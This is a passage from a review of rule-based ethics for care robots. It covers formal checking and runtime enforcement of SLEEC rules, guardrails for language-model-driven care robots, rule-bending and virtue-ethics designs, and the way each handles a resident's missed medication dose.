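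Such tools are still being developed. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) demonstrated one that manages SLEEC rules in FRET, existing software for formalising requirements.

### When a robot passes the checks and is still wrong

The dressing robot's fall rule has a serious fault that the 2025 checks did not find. The rule requires the robot to call support after a fall, with one exception if the user does not assent and another written as "unless emergency". Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs assent only if there is no emergency. But in their translation, the last true exception takes precedence, and "unless emergency" has no duty attached, so the rule does not require the robot to do anything in an emergency, including call support.

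As the article describes the design, the robot's call for support after a fall depends on the user's assent. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the robot may leave them without help. The design still passed the check against the fall rule, and in this case the rules do not conflict and the robot does not break them. A check for undesirable behaviour would find the fault if somebody described a fall in an emergency with no call for support. The exception should instead read "unless the user does not assent and there is no emergency".

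The rule on dressing time is also doubtful. The robot has two minutes to dress the user, but only 90 seconds if the room is below 19 °C and 60 seconds if it is below 17 °C. The aim is to keep the user from getting cold, but hurrying could hurt someone with a stiff arm. The robot can control the heating, so a better rule would oblige it to warm the room first. No consistency check could lead to this improvement, because finding it requires knowing what the rule is for.

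The design also passed this rule, partly because the model produces the event "dressing complete" whenever dressing ends, whether or not the robot has succeeded. A robot that gives up after 40 seconds with one sleeve on would therefore meet the deadline. The proof also relies on an assumed time for dressing, so it does not apply to a user who takes longer.

The rule about curtains obliges the robot to open them if the user is highly distressed. The checker reported that the design follows this rule, but according to the article's text, the robot would refuse a highly distressed user's request. The text is probably wrong, because the checker works from the diagram. But a nurse or lawyer asked to approve the design would be more likely to read the text than the diagram.

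Even an accurate model of the software leaves out much of the robot's surroundings. The fall rule starts with the event "user fallen", which depends on the watch and the cameras. If they miss a fall, the event never occurs, so the robot has no duty to call and the proof remains valid even though the user has fallen. Checks during operation can catch some differences between the robot and its model, but they depend on the same sensors.

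## Enforcing rules while the robot is running

Runtime enforcement means watching a system while it operates and changing its behaviour so that it keeps to its rules. De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcement system called SLEEC@run.time for their exercise coach, the humanoid that supports diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. It works alongside the robot's main program and steps in only when a rule applies. The coach has nine rules:

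| When they apply | Number | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 3 | Greeting the patient, closing the door, a room that is too warm |
| Training | 2 | A patient who stops exercising or complains of being tired |
| Mealtime | 2 | A patient who is not ready to eat or wants food outside the diet |
| Any time | 2 | Requests for a patient's data, requests for food between meals |

### From a sensor reading to a task

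Suppose a patient is in the middle of a set of squats at 10:30 and says, "I'm tired. Can I have something to eat?" The patient's smartwatch shows low glucose. The system responds in four steps:

1. *Monitor the conditions.* The monitor collects readings through the robot's own interfaces and turns them into the true-or-false conditions that the rules use. For example, a room counts as too warm from 26 °C. Here, the patient is exercising, has complained of being tired, has asked for food between meals and has low glucose.
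2. *Evaluate the rules.* Whenever a condition changes, the enforcer runs the rule model for one step. The model is an abstract state machine, a program built from if-then rules that all take effect at the same moment.
3. *Issue the obligations.* The rule on food between meals obliges the robot to give the patient a snack that the diet allows and to inform the nurse. The rule on tiredness obliges it to encourage the patient.
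4. *Translate them into tasks.* The executor turns each obligation into tasks that the robot can perform. The robot's own task manager then puts them ahead of whatever it had planned.

In this case, the robot has to hand over a snack and urge the patient to keep exercising. The software issues both duties unless an engineer has listed them as incompatible.

The task manager can switch tasks safely only from a stable state. This is sensible, since a new duty should not make the robot drop a tray halfway to the table, but it means an urgent duty may have to wait.

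When no rule is triggered, De Sanctis and colleagues call the system's state "ethics-respectful" if the rule set is complete and "ethics-disregarding" if it has a gap. The enforcer can't distinguish between the two, so a log with no triggered rules is poor evidence that a session went well.

### Replacing rules during operation

The rule model runs on its own server. An administrator can upload a new version while the robot is working, without changing the robot's main program. A centre could use this to remove the encouragement for a patient who finds it patronising.

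Adding a rule is easy only if it uses conditions and actions that the system already has. The monitor links each condition to sensor data, and the executor links each obligation to something the robot can do. A rule about slurred speech, for example, would need a new detector first.

Calinescu and colleagues describe similar guardrails for their meal-reminder robot. People can revise, extend or temporarily override these guardrails. An override is useful when a rule is clearly wrong for a particular patient. The log should record who ordered it and when it ends, because a temporary exception could otherwise easily become permanent.

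De Sanctis and colleagues loaded each rule set before a test began, so they didn't test rule changes partway through a task. Waldner and colleagues tested such changes with their simulated robot arm. In 400 runs, they added a rule at the third step and withdrew any permission to have the cube in the centre square. The cube was in the square at that point in 152 runs, and it had been there with permission in 112 of them. Under the fallback duty to leave, the arm moved the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

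### How fast and how accurately it runs

To test the coach's rules, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and listed the obligations each case should produce. They used a small wheeled robot in place of the humanoid. The robot ran software that imitated the sensor readings and recorded the resulting tasks, while the enforcement system ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi. All 750 cases produced the expected obligations.

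| Part of the system | Mean delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 1.68 ms | 8 ms |
| Enforcer, including the rule engine | 43.6 ms | 56 ms |
| Whole enforcement system | 76.1 ms | 93 ms |

A delay of less than a tenth of a second hardly matters to a patient resting between exercises. The rule engine accounts for only about 2% of the mean delay, so a faster engine would make little difference. The measurement begins when the test software changes a condition and ends when the robot receives the obligation. It excludes the time needed to recognise that a patient is in pain and any wait for the robot to reach a stable state.

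De Sanctis and colleagues also give an average of 0.113 ms for 250 cases on a laptop. This is probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.113 seconds, because the rule engine alone never took less than 1 ms in the main test.

"Controlling Social and Healthcare Robots with Rules of Obligation and Prohibition" also tests the rule engine on 110 larger, artificially generated rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. A clause is either the normal duty or one of its exceptions. The engine's running time grew roughly as n^2.07, where n is the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses makes it take about 4.2 times as long. It took about 3 ms for a set the size of the coach's and around 300 ms for 300 clauses.

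This growth is harmless for nine rules. But if a centre wrote a separate copy of the coach's 23 clauses for each of 40 patients, the robot would have 920 clauses, which would take about three seconds to evaluate if the trend held. The robot could avoid this delay by loading only the current patient's rules.

The researchers also demonstrated one of the rules, for exercise coaching, on a real humanoid robot, ARI. The robot displayed an exercise and, when the conditions called for it, asked how the user wanted to proceed. The prototype does not implement time limits, although the rule's normal duty includes a one-minute rest. Time limits matter even more in the mealtime rule, because without a working deadline the robot has no cutoff for when to stop trying to wake a patient and alert a nurse instead.

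### A perfect score for a faulty rule

The expected answers in the 750 cases came from the rules themselves, so the perfect score shows that the software executes the rules faithfully, but it is not evidence that the rules are good. The number of cases is reasonable for testing the software, because a fault that affected one random case in 250 would have only about a 5% chance of going undetected in all 750.

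For example, when a patient has finished all ten squats with a painful knee, the robot passes the test if it shows the next exercise and fails if it calls a nurse.

The tiredness rule has a more dangerous fault. Tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar, but during training the rules use the robot's glucose readings only if the patient asks for food. If a patient with low glucose says only "I'm tired", the robot encourages them to continue, or does nothing if they have asked to exercise in silence. Further tests against the same rules would not reveal this fault.

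The tiredness rule came out of the expert review, in which one of the four reviewers helped to draft it and another refined it. All four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods, though De Sanctis and colleagues call them domain experts. Their expertise covered logic, formal verification, software engineering and the ethics of autonomous systems, and the researchers report no clinician or patient among them.

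Two of the researchers interviewed each reviewer separately. They asked whether each rule was correct and effective, whether its principles and labels were right, and, at the end, whether any rules were missing. They revised the rules between interviews, and the last reviewer suggested only minor changes. Those minor changes are weak evidence that the rules were finished, because someone with a different background might still have found serious faults. Three of the four reviewers contributed changes to the rules about a warm training room, but those rules still contain the mistaken "not".

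A better test would take the expected answers from a source other than the rules. For example, diabetes nurses who haven't seen the rules could say what the robot should do in 50 situations. Any difference between their answers and the robot's behaviour would point to a possible fault in a rule. A care home would learn more about the quality of the rules from these 50 cases than from the 750 random ones.

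### Computing duties for many residents

A robot with a small on-board computer needs an efficient way to work out its duties. In *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots’ Decision Making Using Datalog*, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard translated SLEEC rules into Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from a database. The robot supplies facts, such as who is dressed and who has asked for the curtains to be open, and the program derives its duties from them. To keep this fast, they assumed the rules are consistent and contain no time limits.

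Datalog has variables, which the formulas in the 2015 governor lacked. The statement `dressed(u)` can be true of any user u, so a single curtain rule covers every resident, and only the number of facts grows with the number of residents.

On a laptop, the program took about 12 seconds for a million users and ten million rooms. Adding rules slowed it down more than adding facts. In a separate example about charity donations, it took up to 15 minutes for 1,000 rules. A care home with 40 residents and a few dozen rules is much smaller than either test, so the method would probably run well on a robot, but Mirani and colleagues left that for future work.

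The paper's curtain example shows how a rule for one person can fail when several people share a room. The program checks only whether the person who asks is dressed. Suppose Anna is dressed and asks the robot to open the curtains while her roommate Maria is undressed. The robot then has a duty to open them, which would expose Maria. If Maria asks too, the program derives both a duty to open the curtains and a duty not to. The program should check that everyone in the room is dressed, a condition Datalog can express.

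### Exceptions as layers of the robot's code

SLEEC@run.time overrides the robot's tasks from outside. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the exceptions into the tasks instead. In context-oriented programming, an action can have several versions, called layers, and the software switches between them as circumstances change.

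For the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains in the basic version of the action. In the layer for an undressed user, it refuses and explains why. In the layer for a highly distressed user, it gives a warning and then opens them. The software tracks the situation and activates the right layer in advance, so the robot runs that version as soon as the user asks.

This design avoids interrupting an action the robot has already begun. However, a developer has to program every version, so adding a response requires changing the robot's code. In SLEEC@run.time, a new rule file can combine actions the robot already has. Casadei and colleagues describe an implementation for a widely used robot software framework but report no tests, so there is no evidence yet on its speed or reliability.

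The three systems also treat exceptions differently, although their authors overlap. Consider again the patient whose knee hurts before the robot has given any encouragement:

| System | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| SLEEC@run.time | Encourages the patient or shows the next exercise |
| Datalog translation | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
| Layers, as Casadei and colleagues describe them in words | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
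| Layers, according to their formula | Does not alert a nurse |

Casadei and colleagues write that the last exception whose condition is true takes precedence, but their formula also requires every earlier exception to be true. A care home that moved its rules from one system to another could lose a nurse alert even if the wording of the rules stayed the same.

### Checking an action before the robot takes it

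The coach's enforcer reacts to a situation that has already arisen. Waldner and colleagues' robot arm, which follows rules in defeasible deontic logic, instead rejects actions that it predicts would break a rule. This is closer to the original military governor. The arm chooses each push in five steps:

1. The planner generates many possible sequences of up to three pushes.
2. A world model, a neural network that has learned how pushes change the scene, predicts the result of each push from the camera image.
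3. Another program reads the cube's position from the prediction.
4. The legal reasoner determines which squares are forbidden, and the planner discards any push that would move the cube into one.
5. The arm makes the first push of the best remaining sequence and then plans again.

The legal reasoning took 16.6 ms per decision, while the planning took 12.5 seconds per push. As with the exercise coach, applying the rules takes little of the computing time. The planner would be far too slow for a robot in the middle of dressing someone.

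Most of the failures came from perception. When the arm received exact positions from the simulator, it complied in 93% of runs, up from 64.7%. The average error in the predicted position was 3.1 cm, on squares 13.3 cm wide, but one error in a hundred was larger than 19 cm, more than the width of a square.

These errors also triggered duties to repair breaches that had not happened. The duty to leave the forbidden square arose 129 times, and in 68 of those the cube was not in the square. A care robot with the same problem might report that it had missed a dose when it had given it, and a nurse might then give the patient a second tablet. The robot should therefore confirm a missed dose with separate evidence, such as the number of tablets left in the dispenser, before reporting it.

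Even a simple ban on a square can have several meanings. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs in four ways:

| What has to stay out of the centre square | Along the whole path | Only where the cube comes to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Every part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| The centre of the cube | 94.8% | 97.8% |

A developer could truthfully report either 65.5% or 97.8% compliance with the same rule, depending on what counts as a violation. If a rule forbids a care robot to enter the bathroom while a patient is inside, the people who write the rule should also decide whether one wheel over the threshold breaks it.

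The arm that followed the rules finished only 66.2% of its tasks, while an arm that ignored them finished 99.8%. A third arm could break a rule and take a penalty if the route was short enough. It finished 95.8% but kept the whole cube out of the centre square in only 44.8% of runs. Penalties may be suitable for preferences, such as keeping out of a resident's way in a corridor, but a robot should not weigh a prohibition that protects a patient against other goals.

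### Rules around robots that use language models

Unlike the 2015 robot with its short lists of sentences, a robot that speaks through a language model can say almost anything, so its rules have to apply to replies that nobody has seen in advance.

Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, found that safety mechanisms in these care robots are still modest. A common one is an instruction in the prompt, such as not to give medical advice. This can make a bad reply less likely, but it doesn't block one. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes a voice assistant for older adults, not a robot, that adds a content filter. Its protocols for self-harm and medical advice are still instructions to the assistant.

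Qiu and colleagues note that few studies report systematically how their robots fail or how staff should step in. In one study they review, Swedish older adults talked with a robot that used GPT-3.5. It often interrupted them, and it also gave slow, repetitive or incoherent replies and outdated information, problems that a rule against medical advice would not prevent.

#### Checking what the robot says

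*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a separate program, called the observer, that checks each reply before the robot speaks. A language model drafts the reply, and the observer scores it against explicit rules. Some rules prohibit certain replies, some shift the robot towards a better kind of reply, and others encourage a reply when it suits the situation.

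One of their examples is a duty to show empathy to a frustrated user. Let f be the user's estimated frustration and e the empathy score of the draft, both between 0 and 1. The rule is active when f is at least φ, and the draft should then have an e of at least τ. Each rule also has a tolerance, ε, so the observer rejects the draft only if τ − e is greater than ε. With τ at 0.50, this gives:

| Empathy score of the draft | Shortfall | Tolerance of 0.05 | Tolerance of 0.01 |
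|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Accept | Reject |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | Reject | Reject |

After a rejection, the model tries again with feedback on what was wrong, or the robot uses a prepared fallback. The observer can also consider earlier turns, so it can detect when a robot has ignored a user's frustration several times.

A tolerance suits rules about tone, where a strict limit would reject many harmless replies. But the scores are estimates, and a draft full of stock sympathy might score highly. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no absolute guarantee.

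The researchers used this approach in a robot that makes small talk and in one that helps adults with autism practise conversation at home. They describe the failures qualitatively and give the figures in earlier publications. Language models told to make small talk drifted back to offering information and help. On a physical robot, replies were often too long, and users noticed when friendly gestures did not match the words. Rewriting a reply also caused short delays, which some people took for thoughtful pauses. Separate software in the home robot decided when it was appropriate to start talking, which gave the whole conversation an activation condition.

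#### Limiting what the robot does

In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, Liu, Vu and Liu (2026) restricted a companion robot to five actions: follow the user, go to a named room, alert staff, fetch an item, or stop. The language model interprets what the user says and chooses from these actions. Other software blocks invalid choices, such as a room that isn't on the map or a trip during an emergency, and the robot then asks the user to clarify.

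They compared it with a system that responds to fixed keywords, using nine instructions and ten trials of each:

| Kind of request | Example | Language model | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Take me to the restroom." | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Indirect | "I feel dizzy." | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Over two turns | The user feels dizzy, then asks for heart medicine | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Total | | 84 of 90 | 44 of 90 |

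The language model handled indirect requests much better than the keyword system, though the keyword system presumably scored zero because nobody had given it a keyword such as "dizzy". Liu and colleagues attribute the model's six errors to ambiguous wording that led it to choose plausible actions that did not fit the protocol. Three of these errors occurred in trials that began with "I feel dizzy".

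The fixed list could not prevent these errors, because the wrong action was also on the list. A list of allowed actions enforces prohibitions well, since the robot can do nothing else, but it does not enforce obligations, such as alerting staff when a resident is dizzy. A simple keyword rule for dizziness, chest pain and falls, running alongside the language model, would cover the most predictable emergencies and leave unexpected wording to the model.

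The robot's response to falls has a similar weakness. A separate vision model detects falls and stops the robot directly, but alerting staff depends on the language model following an instruction in its prompt. That alert is the most important obligation in the system, so the fall detector should send it itself.

The scoring is also questionable. In the heart-medicine trials, fetching the drug for a resident who had just reported feeling dizzy counted as a success. Some heart drugs can cause dizziness, so the robot should have asked a nurse first. The trials took place in a simulated facility, and the raters in a separate user study were aged 20 to 30, so the results do not show how well the robot would understand frail residents.

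Checking replies has the same limit as restricting actions, because a robot that stays silent produces no reply to check. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical therapy assistant that uses a language model. The assistant starts with two ranked rules, the stronger of which requires it to follow the patient's wishes. When it does nothing about a foreseeable risk of harm, outside feedback adds a third rule requiring it to report the risk. For a duty like this, the rule engine has to start from the patient's situation, as SLEEC@run.time does. The language model can then word the report, but it should not determine whether the report is made.

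## Where fixed rules fail, and the alternatives

A duty to report a risk is harder to write when the person at risk asks the robot not to report it. Suppose a care robot reminds a resident to take a tablet. The resident puts the reminder off once, then says "OK" but doesn't take the tablet. When the robot asks about the missed dose, the resident tells the robot not to report it.

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated nearly the same case, although their resident never asks for silence. Their robot has two rules:

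1. It must not disobey the resident's instructions.
2. If the resident acknowledges a reminder and doesn't take the medicine, it must report this to a care worker.

Without the request, the robot can follow the second rule and report the dose. The request creates a conflict, because reporting the dose then breaks the first rule and not reporting it breaks the second.

Any fixed order of values suits some cases and not others, and a ranking of the two rules would suit only some medicines. If obedience came first, the robot would stay silent even about insulin, where one missed dose can be fatal. An "unless" clause about the medicine would fix this, but only if somebody thought of it in advance. Researchers have tried several ways of deciding which rule should take priority without writing out every exception.

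### Bending a rule

Pro-social rule bending means deliberately breaking a rule for somebody's benefit, as a nurse might do by letting a dying patient's family stay after visiting hours. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) describes a simulated robot that can do this. In its test case, a resident tells the robot not to follow them into the bathroom. Following the instruction protects the resident's autonomy but could cause the robot to miss an emergency, a conflict similar to the one over a missed dose.

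The robot's job is to follow the resident around the home and record daily activities. It can wait outside, go in or go to its charger. Every 30 seconds of simulated time, the software works through four steps:

1. It checks which rules each action would break. One rule forbids the robot to enter the bathroom until the resident lifts the ban.
2. It scores each action for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing and the robot's availability. Disobeying an instruction scores −0.7 for autonomy and obeying one scores 1. The wellbeing score falls the longer the resident is out of sight.
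3. It finds the three most similar cases in a store of expert judgements, which an experienced elder-care practitioner had checked. Closer cases count for more.
4. It compares the result with the robot's settings for the three values, here 9 out of 10 for wellbeing and 3 each for the others. The robot bends a rule only if the stored judgements and the settings both favour it.

The researchers compared this robot with one that only follows rules and one that only adds up the scores. Bathroom visits took ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five.

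| Situation | Rules only | Scores only | Rule bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ten-minute visit | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Resident never comes out | Never goes in | Goes in after a long wait | Goes in after about 15 minutes |
| Resident takes 20 minutes | Waits | Waits | Goes in for no benefit |
| Robot's battery is very low | Does not check on the resident | Leaves to charge as soon as it needs to | Stays as long as it can, charges, then checks |
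| Resident has had an injury in the bathroom before | Waits | Goes in sooner than usual, but still late | Goes in sooner |

The second and third situations look identical from outside the door for the first 20 minutes, so the robot has to treat them the same way. If visit lengths follow a normal distribution, about 16% of ordinary visits last longer than 15 minutes, and the robot would walk in on those visits even though nothing was wrong. That is a lot of intrusion for a resident who has told it to stay out, and five simulated situations can't show whether the extra safety is worth it.

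The comparison also gives rule bending an advantage, because the researchers deliberately gave the robots an incomplete set of rules. An ordinary exception that had the robot knock and ask after 15 minutes would have handled the resident who never comes out, but none of the robots could knock or call anyone from outside the door.

Rule bending has a clearer advantage in the last two situations, where the robot adjusts its timing to a low battery or an old injury without a new rule for each. However, its behaviour is harder to predict. To work out when the robot will enter, an inspector needs the stored cases, the similarity measure, the scoring formulas and the settings, and adding one case could change the answer. Explaining a decision afterwards is easier, since the software can list the past cases behind it.

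Arkin's group has also moved towards using stored cases. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, describes an architecture that draws its cases from several ethical frameworks because people do not agree on one correct moral theory.

### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur applied the same design to the missed dose and added a setting for how much risk the robot may take. They call the robot's settings for autonomy, wellbeing and risk its "character", an idea from virtue ethics, which judges people by their character more than by single acts. A practitioner with over ten years of experience supplied the expert opinions.

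When the resident misses a dose, the robot can report it now, record it in the log and close the matter, or remind the resident again. Recording scores 0.5 for autonomy and reporting scores −0.7. Repeated reminders score −0.1 times the number of reminders after the first. The wellbeing score depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses in a row the resident has missed. The software then decides on each action as follows:

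| | The action breaks no rule | The action breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The expert opinion favours it | Allow it | Allow it only if it helps the intended value enough, doesn't harm the other value too much and isn't too risky |
| The expert opinion is against it | Allow it unless it is too risky or does too much harm to the value the expert wanted to protect | Reject it |

The settings determine what counts as "too much". If a value has a setting of C, with a maximum of 10, its lowest acceptable score is (C − 10)/10. For example, if a robot's autonomy setting is 8, the lowest acceptable autonomy score is −0.2.

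Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters on six versions of the case. The simulated resident kept snoozing and acknowledging reminders without taking the medicine.

| Medicine | Doses already missed | Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate | Favours wellbeing, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then reports |
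| Painkiller | 2 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Blood pressure drug | 0 | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reports at once |
| Blood pressure drug | 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Insulin | 0 or 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

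The characters differ only when the danger is mild, which is sensible. But a robot that favours autonomy and avoids risk nags the resident endlessly, because it rates recording as too risky and reminding is the only option left. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this is not ideal but call it predictable, because it is in character. A care home manager who chose "respects autonomy, avoids risk" would probably not predict this behaviour.

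Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each version, and their 48 ratings average 4.1 out of 5. The lowest, a 2, went to the moderate robot for nagging about the painkiller. The ethicists had to take each robot's character into account, so a high rating partly measures whether the robot acted in character. One ethicist gave only a 3 to the two autonomy-minded robots that promptly reported the blood pressure drug, reasoning that such extreme characters should have defied the expert.

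The simulation also doesn't include the request for silence, which would change the most serious case, missed insulin. Without the request, reporting the missed insulin breaks no rule and the expert favours it, so the software allows it. If the robot treats "don't report it" as an instruction, reporting breaks a rule and must pass the tests against the robot's settings. Reporting has an autonomy score of −0.7, which fails whenever the autonomy setting is above 3. The software would also reject recording, because it breaks the reporting rule against the expert's advice, and probably another reminder for the same reason. When several actions are equally acceptable, the robot gives priority to the resident's commands. If it also did so when all actions were equally unacceptable, it would stay silent about the insulin.

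Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately simplified the model and do not intend it for real use, but it still shows how hard the method is to audit. One sentence from the resident could reverse the robot's response to a life-threatening risk, and someone reading a description of the robot's character could not predict this.

Recording a missed dose only delays its disclosure, because an off-site care worker reviews the robot's log several times a week. If a resident asks the robot to keep quiet about a missed dose and the robot records it, the robot should tell the resident that the care worker will read the log.

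The model's main advantage is that staff can adapt it without rewriting the rules. A care home can change the settings or add an expert judgement about a case that the robot handled badly. Ramanayake and Nallur contrast this with an estimate that adapting a self-driving car to one region could take nearly 200 ordered rules. However, each value has only one setting, so the home can't make the robot respect autonomy more with one medicine than with another without changing the stored cases or the model itself.

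### Principles learned from ethicists' judgements

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have the software learn an explicit principle from cases that ethicists have already judged. They start from prima facie duties, which are duties that bind unless a weightier one overrides them. Their program, which Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, described in detail, works in three steps:

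1. An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, chooses the better one and scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty.
2. The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one.
3. It searches for minimum differences that fit every judgement. At first, the principle is so general that it covers every case. The program raises the minimums until the principle no longer covers any action the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes an action the ethicist preferred, the program adds another clause to cover it.

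Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, apply this to a patient who refuses medicine. Where preventing harm matters more, telling an overseer scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, while saying nothing scores −1 and 1. The differences are therefore 2 for harm and −2 for autonomy. From cases like this, the program learned to prefer notifying the overseer if at least one of these conditions holds:

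- Notifying is at least 1 point better at preventing harm.
- Notifying is at least 3 points better for the patient's benefit.
- Notifying is at most 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.

The table applies this principle to three missed doses. The numbers are illustrative, and each is the score for notifying minus the score for saying nothing.

| Medicine | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Result |
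|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 2 | 1 | −2 | Notify, by the first condition |
| A drug that would prevent severe discomfort | 0 | 3 | −2 | Notify, by the second condition |
| A mild painkiller | 0 | 1 | −2 | Do not notify |

The resident's request for silence doesn't change the scores, because autonomy scores run from −1 to 1 and an ordinary refusal already uses the whole range. But the method is good at exposing this gap. Suppose ethicists decide that the robot should normally report a certain missed dose, but not when the resident has asked for silence. The program then detects a contradiction, because the two cases have identical scores but opposite answers. To resolve it, the ethicists have to add a feature, such as confidentiality, or widen the range of scores.

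Anderson and Anderson illustrate the result with an imagined robot, ETHEL. A resident who is busy talking postpones his medicine, and ETHEL accepts this because little is at stake. Later, when a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without it, ETHEL reminds him again and explains the problem. He still doesn't agree, so ETHEL tells a nurse. This is a scenario, not an experiment, although the Andersons had put an early version of the method on a small humanoid robot. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later described versions for a simulated and a real robot.

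To evaluate the learned principles, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, about 60% of the questions came from the cases used in training, and the project's own ethicist, one of the five, agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85%. This is decent evidence that the principles summarise ethicists' judgements, but the test didn't involve a robot that had to work out the scores for itself.

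A learned principle is much easier to audit than the character model. The Andersons' scales allow only 5 × 9 × 5 = 225 combinations of differences, so an inspector could list them all. Even without that list, a literal reading of the third condition shows a fault, because notifying can count as preferable even when it is worse for harm, benefit and autonomy. Presumably no training case ruled this out.

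The principle also generalises from a few cases to many, so people don't have to write a rule for each. However, it isn't directly tied to observable facts. A robot can check whether a patient has missed two doses, but whether notifying prevents one more degree of harm depends on how people set the scores. They therefore still have to resolve the vagueness of clinical guidelines when they choose those numbers.

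### Duties that nobody listed

All of these methods respond to an old objection to rules. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, state it roughly like this:

1. People can write rules only for situations that they foresee.
2. Care produces situations that nobody foresaw.
3. Adding rules makes conflicts between them more likely, and criteria for overriding a rule will probably create further dilemmas.
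4. A list of rules therefore can't be a complete guide to ethical care.

The argument is sound, but a reminder robot needs a narrow job and a safe default, such as calling a person when its rules don't cover the situation, rather than a complete guide to ethical care. Recognising such a situation is harder. When a resident asks the robot not to report a missed dose, the reporting rule applies as usual, and nothing in it marks the request as relevant.

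Methods based on past cases could do better here, because they measure how similar the new situation is to the old ones. An engineer could have the robot call a person whenever even the closest case is too different. The two rule-bending designs consult the three nearest cases, however distant, and don't describe such a limit. Learned principles have the same weakness as rules, since the program will compare two actions even if the feature that matters most is missing from its list.

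Pirni and colleagues propose using two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, to guide attention to the particular relationship between carer and patient. This is reasonable advice for people who design or supervise a robot, but a robot couldn't follow it yet, because Pirni and colleagues left turning it into design requirements for later work.

### Care for a particular person

Even a complete set of rules could miss what one resident needs. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, bases this objection on the work of the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides good care into attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. A good carer notices a need, takes it on, meets it skilfully and pays attention to how the person receives the help. A rule, however, applies in the same way to everyone who meets its conditions. Those conditions may leave out what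 matters about a person on a given day, so a robot can follow its rules perfectly and still give poor care.

Kimani's example is a machine that dispenses the right drug at the right dose but can't judge whether the patient is well enough to take it now or seems more confused than yesterday. The missed dose also requires judgment. The resident may have refused because the last tablet made them sick, because they can't swallow it, or because they have thought about it and want to stop. These reasons call for different responses, but the two rules treat them alike.

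A rule can account for individual differences by obliging the robot to ask questions. "Ask why the resident doesn't want the tablet, and offer to pass the answer to a nurse" applies to everyone but produces different information about each person. Treating people alike can also help a quiet resident whom a tired carer would have overlooked. Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, also accept a supporting role for robots that take over routine tasks, because this can leave staff more time with patients.

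Kimani doubts that the time saved will keep care personal. If nurses watch data instead of patients, they may gradually lose the ability to notice needs the system doesn't measure. This prediction is plausible, but Kimani's paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't test it. A care home could test it by checking whether nurses still notice problems the robot was not built to detect.

The alternatives only partly meet this objection. A care home could give each resident's robot its own character settings, which would be more personal than one rule for the whole building, but the settings wouldn't change on a day when the resident was unusually confused. The stored cases include the importance of the medicine and the number of missed doses, but Ramanayake and Nallur don't mention any record of why the resident refused.

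### What "do no harm" requires

"Do no harm" may look like a simpler starting point than a list of duties. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, argue that healthcare robots need this principle, because clinicians shouldn't use a robot to escape their own obligations. They also show that an engineer can't simply program it. Before a robot can avoid harm, people have to settle at least three things:

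- *Which outcomes the robot is responsible for.* A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused harm, even though it only failed to act, because removing the sponge was part of its task.
- *What counts as harm.* The list has to include emotional harm and loss of dignity as well as injuries.
- *Which harms matter in this situation.* A surgeon's incision is acceptable, while an accidental cut to an artery is not.

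"Do no harm" doesn't settle any of these three questions, and the right response to the missed dose depends on all of them, so the principle could support either reporting it or keeping quiet. If the robot's job is only to give reminders, keeping quiet may merely allow harm. If its job is to make sure staff know about missed doses, keeping quiet is more like leaving the sponge behind. Reporting can also harm the resident's dignity and their trust in the robot. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot may not be responsible for risks that a competent adult chooses to take.

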